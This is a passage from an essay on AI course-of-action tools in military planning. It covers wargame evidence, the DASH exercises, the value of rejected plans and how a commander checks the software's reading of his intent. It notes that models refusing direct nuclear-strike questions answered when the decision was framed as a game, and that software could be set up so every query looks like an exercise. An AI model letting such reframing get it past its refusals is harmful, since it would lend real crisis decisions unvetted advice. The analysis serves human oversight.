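The wording of a request can determine whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's record in games may therefore reveal little about how it would respond to a general in a real crisis. It might refuse, or it might answer because the general's staff had set up the software so that every question looks like an exercise.

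The advice would also come from a system with its own instructions, documents and tools, which Jensen and colleagues say needs separate testing, and a person would read the advice. Researchers could give the same crisis to several staffs, let half of them consult a model, and compare their decisions. Until somebody does this, the games are better evidence of what can go wrong, such as a refusal to concede anything, than of how often it would.

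Contests between people and machines could supply some of the missing trials. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, October 2026) reported plans for Marines and other service members to fight an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and carrier groups. Officers could learn from many such games when to expect the software to play well, but only in the simulator's version of war.

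### Plans that nobody adopts

Some officers see less need to settle whether a machine's plan is right, because they do not intend to follow it unchanged. Ohlund describes software that explores many courses of action, only a few of which commanders carry out. Frost says the software helps leaders to "explore the problem space", and on this view even a plan they discard can be useful.

Officers can learn from a machine's bad plan without trusting it. For example, a staff might intend to supply its forces through one port, and the software might propose landing everything on three beaches instead. The officers reject the idea because beaches are slow, but while working out how slow, they notice that nobody has calculated what would happen if the port closed for a week. They can check that themselves.

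This is probably the best argument for using machine-made plans in strategy, but it holds only if the plans differ in what they assume. The DASH-2 tools produced about 300 solutions per problem, many of them presumably small variations on one another. If the briefing says that the port will stay open, a thousand plans based on it may all depend on the port unless somebody tells the software to plan as though it had closed.

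Rejected plans can also influence a decision. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that offer nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem more normal. An officer given a list that runs from a blockade to a nuclear threat may choose heavy bombing partly because it is in the middle.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Starting from such a plan saves time if what it lacks is obvious. If the problem is harder to notice, such as an infrared sensor that cloud would block, the staff may spend its time polishing the rest of the plan.

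### Setting the objective and choosing what to show

The commander seems the natural person to set the objective. In DASH-2, the tools ranked their recommendations partly by commander's intent, his statement of what he wants to achieve (Collins, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, 2026). But software still has to turn that statement into a ranking. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes that a language model extract the objectives and implied tasks from the written order, and warns that mistakes at this stage make flawed plans much more likely. The commander should therefore read the software's version of his objective before planning starts. Few questions about strategy have a known answer, but he can check this one because he knows what he meant.

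The more plans a machine proposes, the less time a staff has to examine each one. In an hour, the staff can spend 20 minutes on each of three plans, six minutes on each of ten, or 12 seconds on each of 300. Even if 97 per cent of the plans are workable, a list of ten has about a one-in-four chance of including at least one that is not. Three or four plans that rest on different assumptions would probably help more than the ten with the highest scores, since the top ten may be nearly identical.

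Having the staff write its own plan first is more useful in strategy than in targeting, because nobody will ever grade the plans and the staff's own may be the only one to compare with the machine's. Writing a plan also puts the officers' assumptions on paper, which makes it easier to see where the machine's plan contradicts them. In DASH-3, people took about 19 minutes to draft a course of action, which is very little time for a campaign that will last for months. Officers may cling to what they wrote, as many radiologists did to their first diagnosis. A large headquarters could have one group plan alone and another use the software, then have both explain to the commander why their plans differ.
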